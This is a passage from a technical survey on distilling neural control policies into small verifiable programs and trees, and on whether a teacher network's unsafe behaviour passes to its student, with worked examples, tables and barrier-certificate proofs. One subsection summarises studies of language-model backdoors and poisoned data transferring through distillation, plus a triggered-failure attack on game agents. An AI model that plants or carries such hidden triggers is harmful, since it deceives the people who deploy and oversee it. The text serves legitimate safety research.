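One part of the result, the program for acceleration, is very readable. It uses only two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine-speed reading is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

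The student outperformed its teacher in some respects. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the programs finished every time, while the network always crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also steered much more smoothly. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the sketch, which rules out many erratic policies that a network can represent. A student can therefore avoid some of its teacher's faults, although here the improvement came from a well-chosen sketch, not from imitation. The properties that Verma and colleagues went on to prove were modest. One limits how much the acceleration command can change while the engine speed is nearly constant, for example, but none guarantees that the car stays on the track.

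### What the teacher supplies

The row for the program found without the network shows why engineers use a teacher. Searching by reward alone produced a program that took twice as long per lap on one track and no usable program on the other. A search that treats the program as a black box gets only one number from each run, the total reward. A small change to a condition in the program may leave that number unchanged or turn a finished lap into a crash, so the search has no smooth gradient to follow.

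The neural policy, or teacher, supplies a target command for every recorded state. A lap of 1,000 states gives 1,000 targets, and the computer can measure the error at each one without running the system again. Bastani and colleagues found a similar advantage on CartPole, where VIPER's decision trees, trained to imitate a teacher, earned the full reward of 200, while a method that trained trees from reward earned 104.3 after 200,000 runs.

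This advantage is smaller for a single linear formula, since Mania and colleagues found strong linear policies by random search using reward alone. The teacher also supplies a target in every state, whether or not its command there is good. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unsafe states to the imitation objective, and some other methods alternate between imitating the teacher and optimizing reward.

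### Agreement with the teacher as a score

In the corridor example, agreement and reward rank the two students in opposite orders. Which measure to use depends partly on the student's purpose. A student meant to explain the network fails if it earns a high reward by acting differently from the network. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) make this complaint about VIPER in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*. On one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, they found that the success rate of VIPER's explanations dropped to about 40 per cent. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's.

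If the student is going to replace the network, its reward matters more than how closely it matches the network, and a small student may do better without imitation. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that small trees trained by VIPER performed significantly worse than the best trees of the same size. A small tree can't represent a complicated teacher, and imitation uses some of its few branches on states that the tree never reaches. When they optimised trees directly for reward, trees with seven decisions came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 problems. However, their method needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which limits it to small problems.

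Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, combine the two goals. Their student computes a weighted sum of the state variables for each possible action and converts the sums into probabilities π_θ(a|s), where θ stands for the weights. The algorithm, called EXPLAIN, adjusts θ to maximise

Σ [π_θ(a|s) A(s, a) − η(π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²]

over the recorded states and all actions. π_E(a|s) is the teacher's probability for the same action. A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the teacher's usual behaviour. The second term is ordinary cloning, and η sets its strength. VIPER's weight depends only on the worst action in a state, but the advantage distinguishes between all of them, so EXPLAIN can tell a harmless disagreement from a costly one.

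Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with 100 possible actions. They deliberately gave several actions the same effect, which suits the method. Cloning alone came close to the teacher, and adding the advantage term raised the average reward and made it more consistent over six training runs. Cloning alone was enough on a second problem, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The researchers also distilled a trading policy from boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. The linear student's rule was simply to buy when the buy orders at the best price outnumber the sell orders, and to sell short in the opposite case. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

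EXPLAIN needs only a fixed set of recorded runs and works without querying the teacher again. This helps when the teacher is no longer available, but it means the student trains only on states the teacher visited, which is the weakness DAgger was designed to fix. The accompanying theory bounds the student's loss of reward by the squared difference between the policies multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³). With a typical discount factor of γ = 0.99, this constant is 495,000, while the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the student is almost identical to the teacher.

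Other recent work still scores students purely by agreement with the teacher. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) distils the networks of simulated creatures that wander over a grid and eat grass. Each network has 300 weights and maps 11 inputs, such as the amount of grass in each direction, to one of five actions. The goal is a short formula that gives the same action as the network on as many inputs as possible.

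Wang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on about 450,000 random formulas and examples of their outputs. Given a new creature's inputs and actions, the transformer writes a formula in 0.63 seconds, without a separate search for each creature. On 243 of the more successful creatures, its formulas had higher average agreement with the creatures' networks than those from a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes per creature. One formula moves the creature left, up or right, wherever there is most grass, and down once its age exceeds all three grass readings. This formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs.

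Those inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, not situations the creature had met. A formula could therefore score 99 per cent and still be wrong in the situations that decide whether the creature starves. Wang and colleagues did not report how long a creature would survive if the formula controlled it. They did let creatures retrain their own networks on the formulas and pass them on to others. In a small world where the only permitted formula was "move towards the most grass", the creatures appeared to live longer. In a larger world with the full range of formulas, the effect disappeared. The benefit in the small world can't have come from agreement with the teacher, because every creature received the same formula whatever its network did.

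## How a teacher's unsafe behaviour reaches the student

When a candidate policy is unsafe, the engineer has to change its coefficients and needs a way to tell which changes improve it. Zhu and colleagues judge changes largely by how closely the policy resembles the neural network. Shi and colleagues object that copying an unverified network "may give inappropriate feedback" and could teach the linear policy unsafe commands, so Aegis uses reward instead.

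They make this argument in a single sentence and don't test it. None of their experiments replaces reward with imitation while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Good evidence shows that trained networks are often unsafe, but it is harder to establish whether students pick up their faults, because that depends on the data and the kind of student.

### How often trained networks fail

In runs from random allowed starts, Shi and colleagues' eight unprotected networks broke their safety specifications 7.9 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between systems:

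| System | Main safety limit | Unsafe runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | pitch and yaw within 90° | 182 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m long | angle within 30° | 166 |
| CartPole, larger network | pole within 30°, cart within 0.3 m | 96 |
| Self-driving, narrow road | within 1.5 m of the centre line | 60 |
| CartPole, smaller network | pole within 30°, cart within 0.3 m | 47 |
| Pendulum, 1 m long | angle within 30° | 41 |
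| Self-driving, wide road | within 2 m of the centre line | 35 |
| Four-car platoon | gaps between cars | 7 |

The quadcopter has the worst record even though its limits are loose. On CartPole, the network ten times larger failed about twice as often as the smaller one, but two networks are weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

Very few commands cause these failures. The finished Aegis shield prevented all of the quadcopter's violations by replacing 232 of the five million commands in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or about one in 20,000. This is a rough estimate of how often the network's commands are unsafe, because each replacement changes the rest of the run.

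These figures show that the teachers are faulty, but not that students inherit the faults, because Shi and colleagues did not fit students to these networks and count how often the students failed.

### Faulty commands as correct answers

A system with a single state variable is enough to show how a fault can pass from teacher to student. Suppose the next state is

x' = 1.2x + u

The system is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1, and it can start anywhere with |x| up to 0.8. Without control, x grows by 20 per cent per step. The teacher's command is u = −x when |x| is at most 0.5, and u = 0 otherwise.

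Near the target, each step under the teacher multiplies x by 0.2, so the state shrinks almost to zero within a few steps. But from x = 0.6 the teacher does nothing, and the state grows to 0.72, then 0.864, then 1.037 at step 3, which is unsafe. The teacher fails from every allowed starting state beyond 0.5.

In imitation, the teacher's command is correct by definition. At x = 0.6 the recorded target is 0, so a student that pushes the state back towards safety scores worse than one that lets it drift. The policy u = −x, applied everywhere, is safe from every allowed start, but its squared error, averaged over all states between −1 and 1, is eight times that of the best linear imitator, which is unsafe.

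The bounds for cloning and DAgger both limit the student's cost only relative to the teacher's. If a failed run has a cost of 1, the quadcopter network's expected cost is 0.182, so the bounds guarantee only that a student with no imitation error would fail in at most 18.2 per cent of runs.

VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues, starts from the loss V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the student's action. This loss is negative when the student's action is better than the teacher's. But VIPER can't minimise it directly, and instead minimises the state's weight multiplied by a measure of disagreement with the teacher. Neither factor can be negative, so any departure from the teacher counts as an error, even when it prevents a crash.

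VIPER's weights reduce the damage in the example. At x = 0.6 the teacher is about to fail anyway, so the worst available command loses only a few steps of reward. At x = 0.4 the worst command can ruin a run that would otherwise have stayed safe, so this state gets a much larger weight. The weights mostly emphasise states where the teacher is right, which leaves the student with little guidance where the teacher is wrong. The student's behaviour in those states depends on how it generalises from other states.

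Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, train decision trees to maximise the advantage of their actions. At x = 0.6, the command −0.6 would bring the state to 0.12, where the teacher can take over safely. This command has a large positive advantage, so training would favour it over the teacher's own. A second version adds a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, which moves the student's actions back towards the teacher's.

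This correction depends on accurate Q-values. When the teacher has no Q-function, both methods calculate a replacement from the log-probability the teacher assigns to each action. The teacher's most probable action then always scores highest, even when it is a mistake.

### How one formula spreads a local fault

A linear student u = −kx has to use the same k everywhere. In the example it is safe from all allowed starts if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, because |x| then never grows. The value that least squares produces depends on which states are in the data:

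| States used for fitting | k | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, up to 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | safe |
| Evenly spread, up to 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.956 | safe |
| Evenly spread, up to 1 | 0.125 | 1.075 | diverges |
| The teacher's own runs | 0.076 | 1.124 | diverges |

When trained on data from the whole interval between −1 and 1, the student multiplies the state by 1.075 at every step. It therefore fails from every allowed start except exactly zero, whereas the teacher fails from three-eighths of the allowed starts. From x = 0.1, the student reaches the unsafe region after 32 steps, although the teacher would have brought that state almost to zero in two or three.

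The fault spreads because the student can't represent "push hard here and do nothing there". Least squares settles on a compromise, and large states dominate it because the errors there are larger. Fitting to the teacher's own runs makes matters worse. A successful run quickly shrinks to states near zero, which hardly affect the fit, while a failing run adds several large states with a command of zero. (The figure in the table assumes evenly spread starts and runs that stop at the limit.)

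A student with a single if-then condition could copy this teacher exactly, so it would fail from the same starting states as the teacher and succeed from the others. More expressive students are better at keeping a local fault from spreading to other states, but they also reproduce the fault more faithfully.

Restricting the student can also remove the fault. If the data contains only states up to 0.5, least squares gives k = 1, and the student extends the teacher's good behaviour to states where the teacher goes wrong. With data up to 0.8, many of the labels are wrong, but the student is still barely safe. It becomes unsafe once the data extends past about 0.855. Imitation can therefore spread a fault or remove it, and a small change in the data can determine which. The imitation loss doesn't indicate which will happen, since it is zero for the student with k = 1 only because the data leaves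 out every state where the teacher goes wrong.

### Asking for commands in unfamiliar states

DAgger assumes that the teacher's commands are worth copying in every state the student visits. But reinforcement learning trains a teacher network mostly on states that its own policy reaches, and the network extrapolates in other states. A student that performs poorly reaches many of these other states.

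In the example, DAgger doesn't make the student safe. Each new run drifts outward and adds more labels of zero from the region beyond 0.5. If the process starts from the teacher's runs, k rises from 0.076 to about 0.13 over the rounds and then stays there, below the 0.2 that safety requires. The data now matches the states that the student visits, so the problem is the teacher's labels rather than covariate shift.

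Li and colleagues raise the related concern that some of the states VIPER adds might never occur under the teacher, yet still affect the structure of the tree. On Pong, they measured the distance between the distributions of states that the teacher and the students visited, where zero means the distributions match. The distance was 0.3445 for VIPER's students and 0.0871 for students of a combined method, which used advantages and only the teacher's runs. The two groups of students played about equally well.

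However, when Li and colleagues left the added states out of VIPER and changed nothing else, the average score fell from a perfect 21 to −7.6.

### How a high agreement score hides a fault

If a safe quadcopter and an unsafe one differ in only one command in 20,000, a student that copies all of the teacher's mistakes will agree with the teacher only about 0.005 per cent more often than a student that corrects them, which is too small a difference to show in any ordinary fidelity score.

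Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, calculate how much a good score guarantees. They trained neural policies for a team of five simulated drones that search for targets on a grid, and fitted a decision tree to each drone's policy. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of test cases. If ε is the rate of disagreement and H is the number of steps in a run, then the probability that the network fails satisfies

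p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

The bound holds because the two policies produce the same run until they first disagree, and the chance that they disagree at all in H steps is at most Hε. The same argument works from network to tree. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the extra term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. For the bound to limit the difference to one percentage point, the tree would have to agree with the network in 99.995 per cent of cases.

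The location of the disagreements matters more than their number. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7 per cent of them occurred when two drones were close enough to be at risk of colliding. Another 68 per cent were in crowded areas with at least three other drones in communication range. The trees' safety was therefore much closer to the networks' than the bound could guarantee. The trees could have been much less safe with the same fidelity score if the disagreements had been concentrated around near-collisions.

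### Direct tests in classifiers and language models

To test directly whether students inherit a teacher's faults, researchers would fit the same kind of student to each of several teachers with known faults, then count the students' failures from the same starting states. They would also need students trained without a teacher for comparison, since a student can fail simply because the task is hard. Few studies of control policies come close to this. Researchers have done more with classifiers and language models, although neither has a closed loop like that of a physical system.

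Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sounds and text. In their main experiments, the student had the same architecture and initial weights as the teacher. The controls were an ordinary network trained on the data in a different order and a network that learned from uniform probabilities instead of the teacher's outputs. They measured each network's agreement with the teacher separately on inputs the teacher classified correctly and inputs it misclassified.

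Distillation often transferred very little. When it transferred a substantial amount, the student's agreement with the teacher rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. In one experiment with small photographs, agreement on mistakes was about 12 percentage points higher than in the best control. The student's accuracy was 64.2 per cent and the ordinary network's was 64.0 per cent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

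This asymmetry may arise partly because two independently trained networks already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise there. They make different mistakes, so agreement on mistakes has more room to rise. Still, the students did learn specific errors, even though true labels made up a tenth of their training signal, whereas a student of a control policy usually has no true labels.

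Tests on language models often use backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) both report that a clean student can acquire its teacher's backdoor when an attacker has tampered with at most a few per cent of the training data. But *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that standard backdoors mostly fail to transfer, because their triggers are so rare that the student almost never sees the teacher respond to one.

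It is also hard to tell whether a student's fault came from its teacher or from the training data. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares distilled students with reference students that learned from the poisoned data without the teacher. In the Llama and Gemma families, the reference students acquired the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, so the teacher added little. In the Qwen family, students needed the teacher to acquire the backdoor.

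Broad tendencies transfer more easily than triggered ones. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students of the model Qwen3-32B became more or less willing to accept harm, matching the version of the teacher that trained them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe tendencies passed to students even through filtered data, raising unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. A teacher that misbehaved only after a trigger did not pass on the behaviour, although the researchers note that they trained the trigger only weakly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* offers the explanation that a broad tendency slightly alters the teacher's output almost everywhere, while a triggered fault leaves no trace in data without the trigger.

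The same distinction applies to the one-variable example, where the teacher's fault lies entirely beyond 0.5, so data from within that limit contains no sign of it. Unsafe behaviour can also, more surprisingly, transfer through data that seems unrelated to it, but this is probably not a concern for linear policies. It appears to require a teacher and student that started from the same base model, which a neural network and a linear formula do not.

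### Direct tests in control

Farooq and Iqbal's work on drones is one of the few to compare the failure rates of students and teachers. The trees, which were the students, had a 0.3 per cent probability of a collision during a run and a 2.1 per cent probability of crossing the boundary, compared with 0.2 and 1.8 per cent for the networks. The trees' figures come from a mathematical model that sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one. Without that randomness, they fall to 0.25 and 1.9 per cent, which are very close to the networks' figures. But Farooq and Iqbal did not report whether the trees and networks failed from the same starts, and they did not fit trees to a more dangerous set of networks. The similar failure rates could come from the trees inheriting the networks' unsafe behaviour or from the difficulty of the task.

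Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, did vary the safety of the teacher. They trained neural students to copy policies that fly a simulated quadcopter to a given target. One teacher ignored safety, another avoided forbidden regions, and a third could withstand the worst disturbances up to a set strength. They measured how far the student's commands were from the teacher's:

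| Teacher | Error for targets in training | Error for new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |

For familiar targets, the students copied all three teachers about equally well. For new targets, their errors were about six and eight times larger with the two safe teachers than with the unsafe one. The unsafe teacher's behaviour therefore carried over to new tasks more easily, and a safe teacher did not reliably produce a student with the same safe commands. These errors measure how far the student's commands were from the teacher's, not how often each student entered a forbidden region.

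Slutzky and colleagues also found a mathematical reason for the difference. They studied linear systems in which the best policy is itself linear, and the task is a matrix that sets how heavily the reward penalises each kind of deviation. Under certain conditions, the coefficients of the safe policy can change much faster than those of the unsafe one as the task changes. The ratio of the two maximum rates is at least

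α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

Here A describes how the state carries over to the next step, B describes the effect of the command, and R sets the penalty for large commands. The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the three matrices line up. With one state variable and B = R = 1, the ratio is at least 1/(6|A|). This lower bound is about 17 when A = 0.01. When A = 0.2, the bound is below 1, so it doesn't show that the ratio exceeds 1, but the ratios that Slutzky and colleagues estimated numerically were consistently above 1.

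In CartPole, Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree that was unstable with one teacher and stable with another. The tree seems to have inherited its stability or instability from the teacher, but the change of teacher may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers also switched from two possible commands to a continuous range and put linear formulas at the ends of the tree's branches. In Pong, they found a fault only in the tree, but they note that the teacher network could have other faults they had no way of finding.

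Deliberate attacks show that imitation can transmit a failure that occurs only under certain conditions. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) describes an attack on agents that play competitive games. The attacker trains the agent to imitate a mixture of two policies, one that tries to win and one that fails as soon as the opponent performs a particular sequence of moves. The trained agent plays normally until it meets that sequence. The attacker ensures that the training data contains the trigger, whereas an accidental fault may not appear in the data.

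A teacher can also cause failures without failing itself. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), an entry in a robot manipulation contest, traces each of its students' failures to a habit of the teacher. One teacher always gripped a peg exactly where it had planned to, so its data had no examples of a peg held off-centre. The student gripped a few millimetres off target and pressed the peg down 6 to 13 mm away from a slot that allowed only 4 mm of error. The team changed the teacher to vary its grip by up to 6 mm and to demonstrate recoveries. Another teacher opened its gripper abruptly. This did no harm when the timing was perfect, but the student let go a step too early and turned the object by 12 to 15 degrees, when only 10 were allowed. It is therefore not enough to check that the teacher is safe, because its behaviour must also leave room for the student's errors.

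Distillation can also remove a fault. *TMT* (2026) studies backdoors in robot policies that respond to camera images and spoken or written instructions, and it uses the faulty policy as its own teacher. It runs two copies of a scene, one normal and one containing the trigger, and applies the same commands to both. The teacher receives only the normal scene, and the student learns to issue the teacher's commands in both. As with the data limited to |x| ≤ 0.5 in the one-variable example, the student learns only from commands given where the teacher behaves well. But the engineer has to know what triggers the fault to set up the second scene, and an engineer with an unverified network usually doesn't know that.

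## Imitation under a proof of safety

An engineer who doesn't know where the teacher goes wrong can still check the finished student. Zhu and colleagues build this check into the definition of the student they are looking for. Among all programs of a given form that a computer can prove safe, they want the one closest to the network:

P* = argmax d(π, P), over all P in Safe

Here π is the network, P is a candidate program, d measures closeness, and Safe is the set of programs with a safety proof. If copying one of the network's mistakes makes a program unsafe, that program isn't in Safe, however closely it resembles the network. This is the best available reply to Shi and colleagues' objection to imitation. The only harm a faulty network can still do is to make a safe program harder to find.

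### What the search rewards

The search scores a program by running it in simulation and giving each state sₜ in the run a score of

- −(P(sₜ) − π(sₜ))² if sₜ is safe
- −MAX if sₜ is unsafe

where MAX is a large constant. It then adjusts the program's coefficients, θ, to raise the expected total.

This objective is only partly imitation. The argument about inherited faults applies only to the squared difference, which measures error against the network's command in every safe state. The penalty doesn't depend on what the network would have done, so the two terms can conflict. If the network's command in a safe state leads to a crash ten steps later, copying it reduces the squared difference but incurs the penalty.

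The search starts with all coefficients at zero. In each round it draws a random direction δ, runs the program with coefficients θ + νδ and again with θ − νδ, where ν is a small number, and compares the total scores d₊ and d₋. The update is

θ ← θ + α((d₊ − d₋)/ν)δ

where α is the learning rate. If moving along δ improves the score, θ moves that way, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. The search only needs the network's output in each state, so it never has to look at the weights.

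The one-variable system from the previous section, x' = 1.2x + u, shows how the two terms interact. DAgger copied a teacher that does nothing beyond 0.5, and settled on a student u = −kx with k at about 0.13, below the 0.2 that safety requires. Under Zhu and colleagues' objective, a student with k = 0 spends most of a long run in the unsafe region and is penalised at every step there. A larger k delays the crossing into that region, so the penalty pushes k up until it passes 0.2 and the crossings stop. After that, only closeness to the teacher matters, and for starts spread evenly up to 0.8 the best k is about 0.62, well above the safety threshold.

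The closeness term helps here because the search measures it on the student's own runs. A student that returns quickly to zero spends little time in the states where its output differs from the teacher's. DAgger does not account for this effect because it treats the collected states as fixed during each fit. But closeness alone could leave the search stuck at k = 0. There the student does nothing, which exactly matches the teacher in states beyond 0.5, while a slightly larger k produces enormous errors late in a long run, when the state has grown very large.

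Zhu and colleagues found that in their 18-variable oscillator, the safety penalty affected the search more than resemblance to the network did, because the network gave so many unsafe commands. It failed in 371 of 1,000 runs. Even a good score covers only a finite number of runs of finite length, so the program also needs a proof of safety.

### How a barrier certificate proves a program safe

The proof has to produce an inductive invariant, the kind of region introduced earlier that the system can't leave. Zhu and colleagues describe the region with a polynomial E, and the invariant consists of the states where E is zero or negative. E must meet three conditions:

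1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state s.
3. E(s') − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s' in one step.

A polynomial that meets them is called a barrier certificate. Every run starts with E at or below zero, E can never rise, and an unsafe state would need E above zero. The argument covers unlimited time although the third condition looks only one step ahead. (The barrier function h described earlier has the opposite sign, so it is positive inside the region.)

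In the one-variable system with k = 0.62, each step multiplies x by 0.58, and E(x) = x² − 0.9 is a barrier certificate. In the unsafe region x² is more than 1, so E is above 0.1. At the allowed starting points x² is at most 0.64, so E is at most −0.26. One step changes E by 0.3364x² − x² = −0.6636x², which is never positive.

For a larger system, a computer has to find E. The engineer chooses a maximum degree, and a solver looks for the coefficients of all the terms up to that degree. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients with two state variables and 7,315 with 18. Each condition requires a polynomial to be non-negative, which is hard to check in general. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) explains the usual shortcut, which is to try to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² can't be negative because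 it equals (x − y)² + y².

The first two conditions apply only in part of the state space, so the solver may also use terms that are non-negative there. In the example, x² − 0.9 equals (x² − 1) + 0.1, and x² − 1 is non-negative when |x| is at least 1.

The search is efficient because the average of two valid certificates is also valid, so the solver can't get stuck at a poor solution. The third condition is stricter than an invariant needs, partly to preserve this property. An invariant only requires that E never become positive, but the condition forbids E from rising at all, even deep inside the region. The looser requirement would allow more certificates, but their averages might not be valid.

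A higher degree allows more complicated regions but gives the solver more work. Zhu and colleagues measured the verification time for three systems, with a limit of two hours:

| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none found | 22.6 s | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving | none found | 24 s | 25.1 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 172.9 s | 540.2 s | none found |

Shi and colleagues re-ran the method on their own systems with degree 1, and it never converged. This was inevitable, because a polynomial of degree 1 that is positive at both +30° and −30° is also positive halfway between them, where the pendulum is allowed to start.

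### The counterexample loop

When the solver finds no certificate, it doesn't produce a run that goes wrong. The program may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a more complicated invariant. Zhu and colleagues therefore use "counterexample" in a weak sense, for a starting state from which they have not yet proved the program safe. Their loop works as follows:

1. Pick an allowed start that lies outside every invariant found so far.
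2. Draw a box around it, at first large enough to contain the whole starting set.
3. Fit a linear policy to the network by random search, using runs that start inside the box.
4. Look for a barrier certificate for those starts.
5. If there is none, halve the box and return to step 3.
6. If there is one, add the policy and its invariant to the program as a new branch. Stop if the invariants now cover every allowed start, and otherwise return to step 1.

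Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, checks whether any start remains uncovered.

The finished program uses the policy for the first invariant on its list that contains the current state. Each policy keeps the system inside its own invariant, so at the next step the program either uses the same policy or switches to one earlier in the list. A program with four branches can therefore switch at most three times in a run, and it can't alternate between two policies.

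#### The Duffing oscillator

The two-branch program for the Duffing oscillator, described earlier, came from two passes through this loop. The first pass happened to pick the starting point (−0.46, −0.36). After shrinking the box, it found u₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y and a certificate E₁, a fourth-degree polynomial that begins with 20.9x⁴ and ends with −680.

The invariant turned out to be larger than the box but still missed (2.249, 2), so the second pass began there and produced u₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y and its certificate E₂. Putting this start and the four corners of the starting set into the published polynomials shows how the two invariants divide the work:

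| Start (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Policy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129 | −164 | u₂ |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −6.6 | u₂ |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 | u₂ |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 | u₁ |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1.2 | 213 | u₁ |

E₁ covers the corners on the left and E₂ covers those on the right.

However, u₁ is in fact safe from (2.249, 2). Consider the energy-like quantity

V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4

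With u₁ controlling the oscillator, V changes at the rate −2.01y², so it never rises above its starting value of about 9.94. Since y²/2 can't exceed V, y stays within 4.5 of zero. By the same reasoning, x stays within 2.4 of zero, and the safety limit for both is 5. u₁ would therefore have kept the system safe from this start, but the loop added u₂ because it had no proof of that. Some branches in a synthesised program may reflect the solver's limits more than any difficulty in the control problem.

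In the last row of the table, the corner (−2.5, −2) is inside the invariant by only 1.2, and changing the leading coefficient of E₁ from 20.9 to 20.95 would put it outside. Such a small change matters because sum-of-squares solvers work with rounded numbers. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) gives an example of a false certificate caused by numerical errors, and warns that these errors grow with the degree of the polynomial and the size of the problem. It recommends checking every certificate again with exact algebra. *Pegasus* (2020) describes an invariant-finding tool that rounds the solver's coefficients and then tests the rounded polynomial exactly. Zhu and colleagues get their certificates from Mosek, a numerical solver, so their proofs need the same exact check.

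### Synthesis times and program sizes

The loop finished on all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' control systems. The median synthesis time was 168 seconds on a desktop computer, and in 12 systems it was shorter than the time needed to train the network. The results for eight of them show what makes a problem hard:

| System | State variables | Linear formulas | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 s |
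| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Self-driving | 4 | 1 | 185 s |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| Oscillator | 18 | 1 | 618 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |

The time taken depends on more than the number of state variables. The pendulum has only two, but with its tight limit it took almost as long as the platoon, which has 16.

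The oscillator is the best evidence that an unsafe teacher can produce a safe student. Its network was the least safe of the 15, yet the loop found a provably safe program in about ten minutes.

Zhu and colleagues also tested teachers in conditions for which nobody had trained them. They trained larger networks and then changed the environment:

| Change | Network failures in 1,000 runs | Time to find a safe program |
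|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s |
| Self-driving: new obstacle | 203 | 392 s |

A single formula was enough in each case. The self-driving network had never encountered the obstacle, so its commands contained no information about how to avoid it. The student had to get that behaviour from the penalty and the proof. Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so fitting a new program was much faster than retraining. None of these experiments compares a safe teacher with an unsafe one on the same system, so they don't show how much time the teacher's faults added.

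### When the teacher misleads the search

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a bad teacher can hinder the search. If the loop keeps halving the box around a start and still finds no safe policy, they suggest that the likely explanation is either that the network itself is unsafe from that start or that a linear formula isn't expressive enough. In both cases the box can keep shrinking forever, and there is also no limit on the number of branches.

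Other methods of this kind have the same weakness. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that a repair procedure that gets its counterexamples from a verifier produces a safe policy if it stops, but that it is not guaranteed to stop in general.

Xiong and Jagannathan, two of Zhu's coauthors, later gave up imitation for this purpose. Their paper, *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports that distillation works well only when the network's objective agrees with the safety objective. With more complex objectives, such as requiring a robot to keep moving as well as stay safe, distillation often failed to produce a linear policy they could verify. The network may then do exactly what it was rewarded for and still be a poor guide to safety.

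Xiong and Jagannathan use the linear-quadratic regulator instead. Zhu and colleagues had found that it can also produce unsafe policies, so Xiong and Jagannathan generate varied policies by randomly changing the regulator's cost function and its model of the system. They then search for the best policy to use in each interval of time, scoring each sequence of policies by a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. They verified systems with more than 800 state variables, compared with 18 in the 2019 experiments. But their method directly handles only linear dynamics, which may change over time, so the two sets of results aren't a like-for-like comparison of imitation with its alternative.

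Recent versions of the loop often have no teacher. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes FOSSIL, a tool that uses counterexamples to synthesise certificates and controllers. In *BarrierBench* (2025), language models propose a controller and a barrier certificate together, given only the dynamics, the starting set and the unsafe set. In one variant of the loop in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), distillation shrinks the certificate, itself a neural network, between training and verification to make it easier to verify. Anderson and colleagues keep a network but repeatedly project it onto a provably safe program during training. In all these methods, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, the guarantee comes from the verifier, and imitation is only one way to produce candidates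 for it to check.

### What the proof assumes

A barrier certificate applies only to the equations that the engineer gave the solver. Zhu and colleagues allow for some error by adding a disturbance d to the dynamics, so that the state changes at the rate f(s, u) + d, and requiring the third condition to hold for every d within set bounds. In their lane-keeping system, d represents the curve of the road, so the proof covers any curve within the bounds but not a sharper one.

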